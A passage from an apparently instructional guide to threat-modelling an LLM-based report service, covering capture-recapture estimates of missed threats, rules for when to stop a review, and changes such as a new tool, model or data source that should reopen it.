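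The estimate is rough even when the assumption holds. With numbers this small, chance alone could move it up or down by about 12. The estimate also depends on how the team decides that two entries describe the same threat. It rises to 60 if a strict reviewer accepts only 10 matches, and falls to 40 if a lenient one accepts 15. The team should agree on the matching rule beforehand and remove false threats first. Two searches seldom produce the same false threat, so false threats usually add to n₁ and n₂ without adding to m.

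A checklist and a scenario search don't fit the assumption, because each tends to find threats that the other misses. The overlap is then too small and the estimate too high. For an invented example, take a system with 40 faults in single components and 20 chains. A checklist team finds 70 percent of the faults and 10 percent of the chains, and a scenario team finds 20 percent of the faults and 60 percent of the chains. The last column is the estimate of a true total of 60:

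| Searches | Threats found by each | Expected overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist and scenarios | 30 and 20 | About 7 | About 86 |
| Two checklist teams | 30 and 30 | About 20 | About 45 |

Two teams using the same method give a better estimate here, and the direction of the error is easier to predict. Both teams find the easy threats and miss the hard ones, so their overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. The result is mainly an estimate of how many threats that method can find. A team can treat it as a minimum if it has removed false threats and kept the searches separate. With a checklist and scenarios, the error could go in either direction. For instance, the estimate could be too low if both searches find the same few obvious threats and little else.

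The two ThreMoLIA runs with extra documentation on the practice bank show how an estimate based on two runs of the same method can be too low. One run found 54 vulnerabilities and the other found 52, with 48 in common, so the formula gives an estimated total of 54 × 52 / 48, or 58.5. Together the runs found 58, so someone who relied on the estimate would have concluded that they had found practically everything, but five more vulnerabilities remained. This is only one case, and the two runs used different amounts of documentation.

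A high estimate of the number of remaining threats is a good reason to continue, but a low one is a weak reason to stop. The estimate also counts nuisances and disasters equally. A team that has two groups for a day can calculate it with little extra work, while a team of three will get more from testing one more path.

### When to stop

No review finds everything, so the team should agree on its stopping rules before it starts, when fatigue or a late release won't influence them. The three rules below are practical suggestions, and a team should meet all of them before stopping.

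A team can consider stopping when new findings have become rare, which it can measure by recording how many new, confirmed threats it finds per hour of searching. A falling rate may only mean that people are tired or keep looking in the same places, so the last few hours should go to someone new or to the other method. If that person finds nothing in t hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/t threats an hour, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. That is one threat an hour after three hours without a finding, or one every two hours after six. This level of assurance might be enough for a small service, but it probably isn't for an agent that can make payments.

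**Someone has traced every serious harm backwards.** The team agreed on these harms at the start, and every route back from them ends at an entry point, a tested control or a condition that nobody can bring about. This rule catches harms that the team never looked at. The first rule can miss them, because a team may stop finding new threats simply by ignoring one of the harms.

**Every high-value path has a tested control or an accepted risk.** A high-value path is one that leads to a serious harm. If no control has stopped an actual attempt on it, someone must accept the risk in writing, and that person should have the authority to pay for a fix. For the report service, this would be the manager who answers to customers, since a developer under pressure to release has a reason to accept the risk. The written acceptance should state the harm, why the company won't fix the problem now, what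 would change the decision and when the acceptance expires. "Low likelihood" isn't a sufficient reason without evidence, because people are often wrong when they feel sure.

Sometimes a team runs out of money or time before it finishes a review. The review can still be useful if its report lists the harms that the team did not trace and the paths that it did not test. Otherwise, a reader will assume that the team checked them and found nothing.

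### What reopens a review

A review describes a system as it was on a particular date. Some later changes require a new answer to only one question, but the changes in the table can invalidate conclusions about parts of the system that did not change.

| Change | Example in the report service | What to look at again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | P3 can send reports by e-mail itself | Every path that relied on the analyst's check, because reports may no longer reach her |
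| New model | The provider replaces the model behind P1 | Every test that depended on how the old model behaved, including attacks that failed |
| New data source | The service imports news about each industry | Who can write that text, and every prompt it enters |
| New permission | P4's account can now change records | Every threat the team rejected because P4 could only read |
| New kind of user | Anyone can register online | Every scenario the team dropped because the attacker had to be a known customer |

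The team can keep a list of the facts that its conclusions depend on, such as "P1 can't connect to the internet" or "only customers with a contract can register", and note beside each fact the scenarios, rejected threats and accepted risks that rely on it. A developer who wants to change one of these facts can then see within minutes what to reopen. Without the list, probably nobody would check, because it would mean rereading the whole review.

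A provider may also change a model without the company doing anything, so the team needs to find out how the provider announces updates. Outside news can also be a reason to reopen a review. If researchers publish an attack on another product, the team should check whether its own system meets the preconditions, even if it ruled out a similar attack last year.

Small changes can add up without any of them seeming important enough for a review, so the company should schedule regular reviews, perhaps once a year for the report service and more often for an agent that acts without approval. At least one person who didn't work on the old review should draw the system before seeing the old diagram. Someone who starts from the old diagram may be no better at noticing a missing component than the mechanics were at noticing the missing branches.
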